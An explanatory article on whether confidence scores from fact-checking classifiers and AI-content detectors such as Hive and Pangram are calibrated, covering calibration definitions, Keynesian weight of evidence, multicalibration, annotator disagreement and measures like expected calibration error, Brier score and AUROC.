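# Calibrated confidence and uncertainty estimates for classifiers that judge whether information is true

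## What does a veracity classifier return, and what would a calibrated confidence add?

A veracity classifier is a computer system that assigns a claim, post, photograph or video one of a fixed set of verdicts about its truth or authenticity, such as "true", "false" or "unverified". Most classifiers also give a number, often a percentage, which readers tend to take as the chance that the verdict is right. That reading is sound only if the number is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given at 80% are right 80% of the time.

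In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café, mocking the rumours. Users ran the clip through Hive, a commercial detector of AI-generated media, which returned "likely to be AI-Generated" with a probability of 96.9%. Some then cited the result as proof that Netanyahu had been killed. The video was authentic. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), who report the case and an audit of five detectors in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, cite matching images and videos from the same café. They suspect that a filter or light edit, which slightly blurred the background, caused the false result. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) also cites the café's own pictures of the visit and earlier footage of its shelves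 and beams. Among the specialists Tuquero consulted, the detection company GetReal Security found no sign of AI, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

A synthetic video would not have shown that anyone was dead, so the users would have been wrong even if Hive had been right. But the percentage probably made things worse. The word "likely" doesn't specify how much doubt remains, while 96.9% appears to limit it to about three chances in a hundred. Whether that figure is accurate depends on what the classifier classifies and how it calculates the number.

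### What the verdicts are about

Rumour verification systems judge stories that are circulating, usually on social media. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Rumour veracity classifier*, for example, is a public service that labels a text "true", "false" or "unverified" and gives a confidence score. GATE Cloud uses "unverified" both for rumours that nobody has settled and for cases where the classification is unclear. The first meaning is a claim about the public evidence, which the classifier can get right or wrong, while the second describes the classifier's uncertainty. A user who sees "unverified" at 90% cannot tell which meaning the 90% applies to.

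Other systems check a claim against documents they are given and typically label it "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The last label means that the documents don't settle the claim. A well-established claim can correctly receive this label if the search missed the relevant page, so high confidence in the label is no reason to doubt the claim.

Detectors of synthetic media, like Hive, classify items by their origin, which doesn't establish whether the accompanying claims are true. For example, people repost real images from past conflicts with false descriptions, according to the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. A detector that correctly labels such a photograph "not AI-generated" does not check whether the caption is true.

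Finally, some classifiers judge a language model's statements, marking each one correct or incorrect, or supported or unsupported by a source. The classifier is often a language model too, and its confidence may then be a number it writes in its answer rather than one computed as described below.

### From input to verdict

A conventional classifier first turns the item into features, a list of numbers that describe it. A neural network learns during training which features to compute. Its last layer combines them into one number per label, the logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ labels into positive numbers that sum to 1:

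$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest $p_i$ becomes the verdict, and *Neural Clamping* (2022), a paper on recalibrating networks, follows the usual convention of treating that highest value as the confidence. If a rumour classifier computes logits of 1 for "true", 3 for "false" and 0.5 for "unverified", softmax gives 0.11, 0.82 and 0.07, so the system returns "false" with 82% confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the verdict unchanged but raises the confidence to 98%. Softmax ensures that the outputs look like probabilities, but not that verdicts given with 82% confidence are right 82% of the time.

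Commercial products add their own steps. In Hive's developer guide, *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground*, the scores for "ai_generated" and "not_ai_generated" sum to 1, as they would after a softmax. For a video, Hive scores frames separately and recommends treating the whole video as AI-generated if any frame reaches 0.9. A frame's score is not a probability for the whole video, and the difference matters more for longer clips, which have more chances to trip the rule. If a detector wrongly reached 0.9 on one authentic frame in a thousand, with errors independent from frame to frame, an authentic clip with 60 scored frames would trip the rule about 6% of the time, since $1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 0.06$. The 6% is only an illustration, because neighbouring frames look alike and real errors cluster.

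Hive calls its scores "confidence", and its *Image and Video Detection* advises customers to refine the thresholds for their own use. Neither guide reports how often items that score 96.9% turn out to be AI-generated, which a reader would need to know to interpret that score. If the Netanyahu result came from the same process, it shows little more than that the clip scored above Hive's recommended threshold.

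### Four outputs that look alike

Suppose the rumour in the example above is that a bridge has collapsed. The classifier labels it "false". That label is enough to sort the rumour, but it doesn't show how uncertain the classification is.

The 0.82 is a score, which can be useful even if it isn't a probability. If false rumours generally get higher scores for "false" than true ones do, an editor can check the highest-scoring rumours first. This ability to rank is called discrimination, and rescaling the scores doesn't affect it as long as their order stays the same.

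Calibrating a classifier's scores requires comparing earlier scores with outcomes. If 640 of 1,000 earlier rumours with scores near 0.82 proved false, then the calibrated probability that a new rumour with a similar score is false is 64%, provided the new rumour resembles the earlier ones.

How precise the 64% is depends on the number of cases behind it. With 640 cases out of 1,000, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 61% to 67%. With 16 out of 25, the best estimate is still 64%, but the interval runs from about 44% to 80%. An editor deciding whether to publish would want to know which interval applies, and can't tell from the percentage alone.

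Products rarely make clear which of these they display. When shirin anlen and Raquel Vázquez Llorente tested public detectors in February 2024 for the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, most tools gave a percentage or a similar range, and others gave only a yes or no. Most online tools also disclosed too little about their training for users to interpret the result. Today's tools disclose more, but the case of Pangram, a widely used detector of AI-written text, suggests that disclosure does not stop people from misreading the display.

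The Reuters Institute gave Pangram a short text that ChatGPT had written, and the tool returned "100% AI generated" with low confidence. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that the percentage is the share of the document that the tool classifies as AI-generated or AI-assisted, so Pangram had flagged the whole text. The verdict was correct, but a reader who took the 100% for certainty would have missed the low confidence reported next to it. The essayist deBoer reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that many people make this mistake. It is partly understandable, because an earlier Pangram test listed results as an "AI likelihood", which the company rounded down to 99.9% to signal that it could never be fully sure, and the percentage on the rival detector GPTZero is the model's confidence in its classification of the whole text.

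The share of text that Pangram reports as AI-written can also be wrong. DeBoer added 71 words from ChatGPT to 239 of his own, and Pangram flagged 100% of the passage with high confidence, although only 23% of it came from ChatGPT. The tool's resolution may explain part of this error. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) put the resolution at roughly 75 words in *Pangram 3.1*, the technical description of one version, and warn that the tool cannot separate human and AI text at the level of sentences.

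Beneath the headline figure lies another number that invites the same error. Pangram gives each segment a score between 0 and 1 for the degree of AI involvement. In Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, the cut-offs are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which divide the scale into human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and AI-written text. A score of 0.6 thus means "moderately AI-assisted" and not "60% likely to be AI". For the later Pangram 4, Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, a review on a software company's blog, quotes the formula from the company's model card:

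$$\text{score} = P(\text{AI-generated}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{AI-assisted})$$

A segment with class probabilities of 62% for "AI-generated" and 38% for "human" scores 0.62. A segment with 40% for "AI-generated", 44% for "AI-assisted" and 16% for "human" gets the same score, even though the probability that AI played no part is more than twice as high for the first segment.

Pangram reports its confidence separately, as high, medium or low. According to the passage Utomo quotes, this measures how sharply the model's internal distribution peaks and "is not a calibrated probability estimate". A high-confidence verdict can therefore be wrong, and the label doesn't show how often that happens. DeBoer found that Pangram rated an essay of about 5,000 words 100% human and a 300-word section of it 100% AI, both with high confidence. He says he wrote all of it himself, but whoever wrote the section,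 one of those results was wrong about it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes an error in the other direction. Pangram 4.1 rated an article 93% human, and the segments it classed as human with high confidence included passages that the article openly credits to ChatGPT. These few cases, some of them picked to embarrass the tool, can't establish its overall error rate, but they make it hard to treat "high" as a substitute for a numerical probability.

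### What calibration means

Write $\hat{y}$ for the verdict, $Y$ for the correct label and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value $c$ that the confidence takes,

$$P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = c) = c$$

Of all the verdicts a calibrated classifier gives with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ will be correct. A newsroom that receives 1,000 verdicts at 97% confidence from such a classifier should expect about 30 errors. It can then weigh those errors against the work of checking everything by hand, which it could not do with a score on an unknown scale.

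This definition looks only at the winning label. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, also gives a stricter one that covers the whole list of class probabilities $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$:

$$P(Y = i \mid f(X) = p) = p_i \quad \text{for every label } i$$

Here $f(X)$ is the list that the classifier returns for the item $X$. The difference matters in practice. Suppose a system labels half of its claims "true" and half "false", always with 80% confidence. If its "false" verdicts are right 90% of the time and its "true" verdicts 70%, its average accuracy is 80% and it passes the weaker test. But 30% of the claims it labels "true" are false, while its users expect 20%.

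Calibration can only be measured across many verdicts, so the Netanyahu video alone cannot show that Hive is badly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would be wrong on about 3 in 100 of the videos it labelled with 96.9% confidence, and this could have been one of them. Testing Hive's calibration would require a large set of comparable videos with known origins.

Summary figures can mislead here too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked language models to name the author of an anonymous text and state a confidence between 0 and 1. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated 25% or more, it named the right author 87% of the time. That group includes confidences from 25% to 100%, so the model could be far too modest, or it could be close to calibrated if most of the answers had confidence near 90%. The result shows that the stated confidence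 is informative, but judging calibration would require the accuracy at each confidence level.

Training does not ensure that a classifier's confidence is calibrated. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so doubling the logits in the bridge example changed the confidence but not the verdict. Developers usually train networks to minimize a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. With unlimited data, this penalty would be lowest for the true probabilities. On a finite training set, however, a flexible network can learn to classify nearly every example correctly and then lower the penalty further just by enlarging its logits. If "false" is correct, raising its probability from 82% to 98% cuts the penalty from about 0.20 to 0.02. The network carries this inflated confidence over to new items, on which it makes more mistakes.

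*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of its day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but were no longer well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer model families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. An accurate classifier can therefore be well calibrated, but a developer has to test whether it is.

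Developers sometimes distort a classifier's scores on purpose. Emi and colleagues adjust Pangram's logits to avoid false accusations, and tune the system so that it is five times less likely to flag a human text than to miss an AI one. This is a reasonable way to choose verdicts, but a probability computed from the shifted logits no longer estimates a frequency unless someone corrects it afterwards.

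Even a correct probability does not identify the source of the doubt. Data uncertainty remains because the evidence is mixed or the label is disputed. Model uncertainty comes from the classifier's limited training and could shrink with more data. The preface to the UncertaiNLP workshop (2025) lists ambiguous wording, differences between individuals, unfamiliar subject matter and modelling choices among the sources of doubt in language tasks. The café video may have involved both types of uncertainty. If Hive had trained on few authentic clips with a blurred background, adding more might have lowered the score. But more clips would not settle whether a real video with an AI filter counts as "AI-generated", and Blachez and colleagues found that the industry has no agreed answer to that question.

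## Why is a single probability not enough, even when it is calibrated?

The calibrated 64% for the bridge rumour can rest on many earlier cases or on few, which seems a good reason to ask for more than the percentage. Standard decision theory does imply that the number of cases makes no difference if an editor has to publish or drop the story at once, but this assumes that the editor acts only once, that 64% is the right figure for this rumour in particular, and that people agree on what would make the rumour false.

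### Two sources, each right half the time

Suppose a newsroom receives reports from two anonymous accounts. It treats each account as having a fixed but unknown reliability $\theta$, the share of its reports that prove true. A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe what the newsroom knows about $\theta$. It is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$:

$$f(\theta) \propto \theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

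The parameters work like counts. After $s$ more reports that prove true and $t$ that prove false, Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a+s$, $b+t$). A newsroom that starts with the flat curve Beta(1,1) and sees one true and one false report from an account arrives at Beta(2,2). If it sees 199 of each from another account, it arrives at Beta(200,200). Both curves have a mean of 0.5, so the next report from either account has a 50% chance of being true. But the central 95% of the first curve runs from 0.09 to 0.91, while the second's runs from 0.45 to 0.55.

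Now three more reports arrive from each account, and all prove true. The probability rises to 5/7, or 0.71, for the little-known account, but only to 203/403, or 0.504, for the well-known one. Someone shown only "50%" for both accounts could not have predicted this difference.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion, which depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, from the "weight" of the argument, which depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, and so provides "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". In one of Keynes's examples, one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers and another holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for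 both urns, but it has more weight behind it for the first. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase "weight of argument" because in law "weight of evidence" typically means the balance of the evidence, which Keynes wanted to distinguish from weight.

The width of the beta curve is a usable but imperfect stand-in for weight. Keynes warned against a similar measure, arguing that the margin of error around an estimate can grow as evidence accumulates. The beta curve narrows over long runs of reports, but it can widen after a single report. For example, an account that the newsroom describes by Beta(1,9) has an expected reliability of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If its next report proves true, the curve becomes Beta(2,9) and the standard deviation rises to 0.11, so the newsroom is less sure even though it has more evidence.

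Other theorists represent a state of belief with a set of probability functions instead of a single number, an approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). For a coin known to be fair, every function in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5. For a coin of unknown bias, the functions can give any value from 0 to 1. This distinguishes Keynes's two urns, but a wide range doesn't show whether evidence is scarce or conflicting. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range is wide even though there is a fair amount of evidence. An editor would respond differently to good sources that contradict each other than to having hardly any sources.

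A set of probabilities can also be so wide that evidence doesn't narrow it. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* credits Roger White and Aron Vallinder with this "inertia" objection. Suppose the newsroom, wishing to assume nothing, starts with every possible beta curve. The range stays at 0 to 1 whether it sees three true reports or three thousand, because the set always contains a curve whose $b$ is large enough to outweigh them. The newsroom can avoid this by allowing only curves with $a + b = 2$. Three true reports then give a range from 0.6 to 1, and 200 true reports out of 400 give a range from 0.498 to 0.502. But the choice of 2 doesn't come from the evidence, and a larger number would give wider ranges, so an interval depends on assumptions just as a point estimate does.

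### What one number is enough for

Suppose that publishing a true report is worth 1 unit to the newsroom and publishing a false one costs 1.5. If the newsroom's beliefs about the account follow the curve $f$ with mean $m$, the expected value of publishing the next report is

$$\int_0^1 \left[\theta - 1.5(1-\theta)\right] f(\theta)\, d\theta = m - 1.5(1-m)$$

The width of the curve does not affect the decision. Publishing is worthwhile if $m$ exceeds 0.6. At 0.5 the newsroom expects to lose 0.25 units, whether the account is the familiar one or the obscure one, so it should drop both reports. Keynes came close to this conclusion. He thought it plausible that weight should affect decisions, but he found it hard to think of a clear example and doubted that the theory had much practical significance.

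In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg posed in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if blue is more probable than red, so no single set of probabilities can justify both. In each case, people prefer the bet whose odds are known.

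The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Al-Najjar and Weinstein for the less flattering explanation that people treat the bet as if whoever offers it could have rigged the odds. That suspicion is often reasonable in fact-checking, since someone who wants to spread a false claim can pick one on which the classifier has little evidence. But that is a reason to raise the probability that the claim is false above 50%, and the formula then works as before. Another defence of the single-number approach is that well-supported probabilities are more resilient, meaning that they change less when new evidence arrives, as the two accounts showed. This is true, but as the encyclopedia points out, it gives no reason to prefer the fair coin for a single bet, so the reply succeeds for one forced choice.

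Most newsroom decisions are less constrained. Suppose the newsroom expects 100 more reports from each account and can first check three. For the obscure account, the chance that all three prove true is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{3} = 0.2$, because each success makes the next more likely. If all three are true, the account's expected reliability rises to 0.71, and publishing each later report is worth about 0.29 units. Any other result leaves the expected reliability below 0.6, so the newsroom keeps dropping the reports. The three checks are therefore worth about $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.29 \approx 5.7$ units, even if the newsroom learns nothing more from the 100 reports. The checks are worth nothing for the familiar account, because even three successes leave its probability at 0.504.

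Keynes could see no evident principle for deciding how much evidence to gather, but this calculation supplies one, which is to keep checking as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost. The newsroom cannot apply this principle with the 50% alone, because it also needs to know how far that probability might move. Holding a story overnight likewise makes sense only if evidence that could change the decision is likely to arrive and the expected gain outweighs the harm from the delay.

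The shape of the curve matters even when no more evidence is coming, if several reports depend on the same account's reliability. If a story is true only when three reports from one account are all true, someone who sees only "50%" on each report will probably multiply and get 12.5%. The right answer is close to that for the familiar account, at 12.6%, but it is 20% for the obscure one. The obscure account also has a 20% chance of being wrong all three times, which matters to a platform that acts on posts in bulk.

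Finally, the model behind the probability may be wrong. Beta(200,200) assumes that the account's reliability never changes. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the account changed hands yesterday, and that the newsroom would use Beta(2,2) for a new owner's reliability. Today's probability is still 0.5. Then ten reports in a row prove true. Under the original model, the probability for the next report rises only to 0.51. But ten true reports in a row are about 35 times more likely under a new owner than under the old one, so the chance that the account has changed hands is now 42% and the probability for the next report is 0.66. A newsroom that had kept only the 0.5, even with its narrow interval, would have missed this increase.

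Every figure in these examples comes from ordinary probabilities, so none of this counts against probability theory. But a classifier that reports only the probability for one claim discards the others, such as the probability it would give after one more piece of evidence. Even the 50% it reports may have more than one cause. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) notes that for a probe that reads signs of truth from a language model's internal activity, a score of 0.5 can mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak.

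### Calibrated for whom?

The expected-utility reply assumes that the probability is right for the case at hand, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 claims are false. A system that gives every claim a 20% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated, because 20% of them are false, but its scores don't distinguish one claim from another. The table compares it with two other systems that are also perfectly calibrated on the same claims. For each system, it shows how many false claims an editor with time for 200 checks would find by starting with the claims rated most likely to be false.

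| System | Stated chance that a claim is false | False claims in each group | Found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% for all 1,000 | 200 | about 40 |
| Moderate | 35% for 500, 5% for 500 | 175 and 25 | about 70 |
| Sharp | 96% for 200, 1% for 800 | 192 and 8 | 192 |

Real systems can come close to the top row without anyone intending it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CONFACT, a set of claims for which a web search returns documents on both sides. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 claims, of which 236 are false, so always answering "no" would be right 82% of the time. One of the tested methods has a language model judge each retrieved passage separately, then takes a majority vote. With each of three older open models, this method was right 83% of the time, more often than the other basic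 methods. But its macro-F1, which measures performance on a scale from 0 to 100 and counts true and false claims equally, was only 49, and always answering "no" would score 45. If every verdict had come with a confidence of 83%, the method would have been perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for finding the true claims.

The constant forecast is an extreme case of the reference-class problem. Every claim belongs to many groups, and the frequency of false claims differs among them. In the earlier example, 640 of the 1,000 rumours with scores near 0.82 proved false. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 concerned infrastructure, and 80 of those were false. The bridge rumour then has a 64% chance of being false if it is grouped by score alone, and a 40% chance if it is grouped by score and topic. Both frequencies are correct. If 20 of the infrastructure rumours came with a photograph, as the bridge rumour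 does, and 14 of those were false, 70% is also defensible.

Keynes noted that, for someone who equates probability with frequency, moving to a narrower class inside the original one adds weight, which favours the 70%. But the 70% is based on 20 cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, while the interval for the 40% runs from about 33% to 47%. A narrower class is more relevant but gives a less certain estimate. At the limit, the class contains only the bridge rumour, so the frequency is either 0 or 1, and nobody yet knows which. The expected-utility formula includes no rule for choosing among these figures.

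The share of claims rated true can differ widely between groups of claims. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from the American sites Snopes and PolitiFact. About 29% of the Snopes articles rated a claim true or mostly true, against 11% from PolitiFact, possibly because Snopes puts more effort into confirming true claims. The combined share is about 20%. A forecast that gave every claim a 20% chance of such a rating would be calibrated overall, but too low for claims from Snopes and too high for those from PolitiFact.

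When the verdict concerns a person, such differences become a question of fairness. Suppose a detector of AI-written text flags 1,000 student essays at 95% confidence and is right about 950. Of the flagged essays, 100 are by students writing in a second language, and the detector is right about only 70 of these. It is calibrated overall, but second-language students receive 30 of its 50 false accusations, even though they submitted only a tenth of the flagged essays. A panel that hears "95%" will overestimate the probability that a flagged second-language student used AI, which is 70%.

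Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this by requiring calibration within many groups at once. Let $Y$ be 1 if a claim is false and 0 otherwise, and let $f(X)$ be the stated probability that it is false. For a chosen collection of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and a tolerance $\alpha$, the requirement is roughly

$$\left|\, P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = v,\ X \in G) - v \,\right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } G \in \mathcal{G} \text{ and every value } v$$

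A developer can start with any classifier and search labelled cases for a group and a confidence level at which the stated probability is off by more than $\alpha$. The developer then shifts those predictions by the gap, $\Delta$, and searches again. Each shift reduces the mean squared error by $w\Delta^2$, where $w$ is the share of the data affected. The error cannot fall below zero, so the process ends as long as the developer ignores groups below some minimum size.

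Multicalibration allows groups to overlap, which partly eases the reference-class problem. If a Spanish-language rumour about a bridge gets 40%, that figure must match the frequency both among infrastructure rumours given 40% and among Spanish-language rumours given 40%. Multicalibration also rules out giving every case the same probability when groups have clearly different base rates. But it covers only the groups that someone chose to include and recorded in the data, and each group needs enough labelled cases. It also does not make the figure a fact about one individual. If the detector lowered its figure for the second-language student to 70%, the panel would have a better estimate but still could not tell whether this student was among the 30 in 100 who had written their essays unaided.

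### When people disagree about the label

We measure calibration by comparing confidence with the correct label, which assumes there is one. To test this for fact-checks, Lee and colleagues found 749 claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had checked independently. The two sites gave the same rating to 69.6% of them. Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" raised agreement to only 74.2%.

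Lee and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the two sites largely agree, because they could explain almost all the differences. In 98 cases the sites' rating systems didn't match. In 59 the sites had focused on different aspects of a claim. For example, both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" over "false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. In another 57 the two claims differed in some important detail. They counted only one real contradiction, which depended on whether "anyone" meant any American, according to the university's press release, *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023).

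This is a persuasive defence of the fact-checkers, but it is less reassuring for a developer who uses their ratings as labels, because the classifier learns from and is tested on the published rating, whatever the reason for it. A system that reproduced every Snopes rating would match PolitiFact on about 70% of the claims both sites rated. If it reported 99% confidence on each claim, it would look well calibrated against Snopes and badly overconfident against PolitiFact.

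Fact-checkers also disagree more about some claims than others. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found fairly good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false". Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, said the two never came close to rating the same claim true and false, in reply to headlines that took Lim's study to mean that fact-checkers contradict each other. According to *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), the two agreed on 49 of 77 shared claims (64%) in Lim's study, and fact-checkers in a Brazilian study agreed on 97 of 142 (68%). Less formal checkers did no worse on a simpler scale. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found that volunteers on Twitter's Community Notes and users who cited professional fact-checks agreed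 on 80.2% of the tweets both had assessed, and agreed far more often about misleading tweets than about those that were not misleading.

One response is to combine several opinions by majority vote, which Altuncu and colleagues describe as the usual approach when several organisations have checked the same claim. This changes what a probability means. Suppose that 70% of competent fact-checkers would call a vague claim "false", and that no further evidence would change anyone's mind. If the test label comes from one fact-checker chosen at random, a calibrated classifier should give "false" a probability of 70%. If the label is the majority vote of three, the probability should be 78%, and with nine it should be 90%, even though nobody has learned anything more about the claim.

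Another option is to preserve the disagreement among annotators. Altuncu and colleagues credit Glockner and colleagues with showing that most datasets consist mainly of clear-cut cases. Glockner and colleagues built AmbiFC, a set of claims paired with Wikipedia passages that may neither clearly support nor clearly refute them. Annotators disagreed more when a claim was underspecified or the evidence made it only probable. Glockner and colleagues also trained classifiers on the spread of the annotators' labels, so that an output of 70% could mean that about seven in ten annotators would choose that label. This is a reasonable target for an ambiguous claim, but it is different from the probability that the claim is false, and a display would have to make that clear. It may also still leave out too much, because a single scale does not easily capture the differences between imprecise, inaccurate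 and outright false statements, as Soprano (2023) argues in *In Crowd Veritas*.

People can also be unsure about a claim whose label is settled. CONFACT contains only claims that fact-checkers had clearly supported or refuted, but searching for these claims returns conflicting sources. One claim is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football over remarks by the French president. The results include the BBC on one side and Iran's Mehr News Agency, which a media-rating site considers untrustworthy, on the other. When Ge and colleagues gave 20 such claims to four language-technology researchers, the researchers often answered "unsure". Their accuracy was 49% without ratings of the sources' reliability and 50% with them. The study is too small to show how common this response is or whether such ratings help. Accuracy near 50% also doesn't show that the researchers were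 guessing, since "unsure" can never match a yes-or-no label.

Still, "unsure" was a sensible description of their evidence, and a forced yes or no would have lost it. It also calls for a different response from the fact-checkers' 70–30 split. A call to the French football federation could settle the Pogba claim, but more reporting would not help with the vague claim, and an editor would do better to ask whoever made it what they meant.

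## How is calibration measured, and how can the measures mislead?

Suppose a developer has decided whose ratings count as correct and runs a classifier on 1,000 labelled claims that were not in its training data. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the classifier gives only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 (85%) | 10 points |
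| 80% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | none |

A reliability diagram plots each group as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right verdicts on the vertical. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Here two points lie below it, so the classifier is overconfident at the top of its range. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace these diagrams to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920 to check rain forecasts. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* points out that a plain diagram doesn't show how many verdicts lie behind each point, so the group of 100 looks as important as the group of 600.

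The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ verdicts are in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. For the table, this gives $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.075$. On average, a verdict's confidence is 7.5 percentage points away from its group's accuracy, but the figure doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Most real classifiers give nearly every item a different confidence, so an analyst has to group them by dividing the confidence scale into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and these bins cause most of the measure's problems.

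### Penalties that favour honest probabilities

Even without that trouble, a low calibration error would not be enough, since a system that attached the overall accuracy, 79.5%, to every verdict in the example would have an error of zero. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes both calibration and discrimination into account. If $p_i$ is the confidence in verdict $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is

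$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every label, which doubles the score when there are two labels.) Log loss, the other common choice, is the negative-logarithm penalty that developers use in training.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true probability. If a verdict has a true chance $q$ of being right and the system states $p$, the expected Brier penalty is

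$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = q$. For log loss, the slope of the expected penalty is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is also zero only at $p = q$. Some penalties that look reasonable, such as the plain distance between $p$ and $y$, lack this property. Under that penalty, if a system had a 70% chance of being right, its expected penalty would be 0.42 if it stated 70% and 0.30 if it stated 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating.

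The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. For a wrong verdict at 99% confidence, the penalty is 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty rises only to 1.00, while log loss doubles to 9.2. At 100%, log loss is infinite. This severity is useful if one confident error could do great harm. But it also means that a single mislabelled claim can dominate the result, and fact-checkers disagree often enough that a test set is likely to contain a few.

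The identity above also shows what a Brier score is made of. In a group with stated confidence $p_k$ and observed accuracy $o_k$, the average penalty is $(p_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging over groups with weights $w_k$, and rewriting the second part around the overall accuracy $\bar{o}$, gives the split that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{base rate}}$$

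The calibration term is similar to the expected calibration error, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. Higher resolution lowers the score, because a system is more useful when it separates its strong verdicts from its weak ones. The base-rate term is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency.

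For the 1,000 verdicts, the Brier score is $0.00675 - 0.00623 + 0.16298 = 0.1635$. The developer would have done slightly better to print 79.5% beside every verdict, which would score 0.1630. Accuracy does rise with confidence, but the overconfidence slightly more than cancels that benefit. The gap is larger in log loss, at 0.534 for the classifier and 0.507 for the constant 79.5%. If the classifier had stated 85%, 75% and 60%, its Brier score would have been 0.1568.

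The base-rate term also makes Brier scores from different test sets hard to compare. A classifier that gives every claim the same probability of being false, equal to the share of false claims in the test set, scores 0.16 when that share is 20% and 0.25 when it is 50%. A Brier score of 0.18 is therefore worse than this constant forecast on the first set but respectable on the second.

### Ranking without a scale

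A separate measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), describes discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher score for "false" than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank claims no better than chance, and 1 means every false claim outranks every true one. The scale of the scores doesn't affect AUROC.

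The table applies all three measures to the constant, moderate and sharp systems from the previous section, which were perfectly calibrated on 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. In the last row, the sharp system ranks the claims in the same order but gives them a 55% or 45% chance of being false instead of 96% or 1%. The calibration error here is for the stated chance that a claim is false.

| System | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
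|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0.138 | 0.734 |
| Sharp | 0 | 0.016 | 0.975 |
| Sharp, squeezed | 0.434 | 0.204 | 0.975 |
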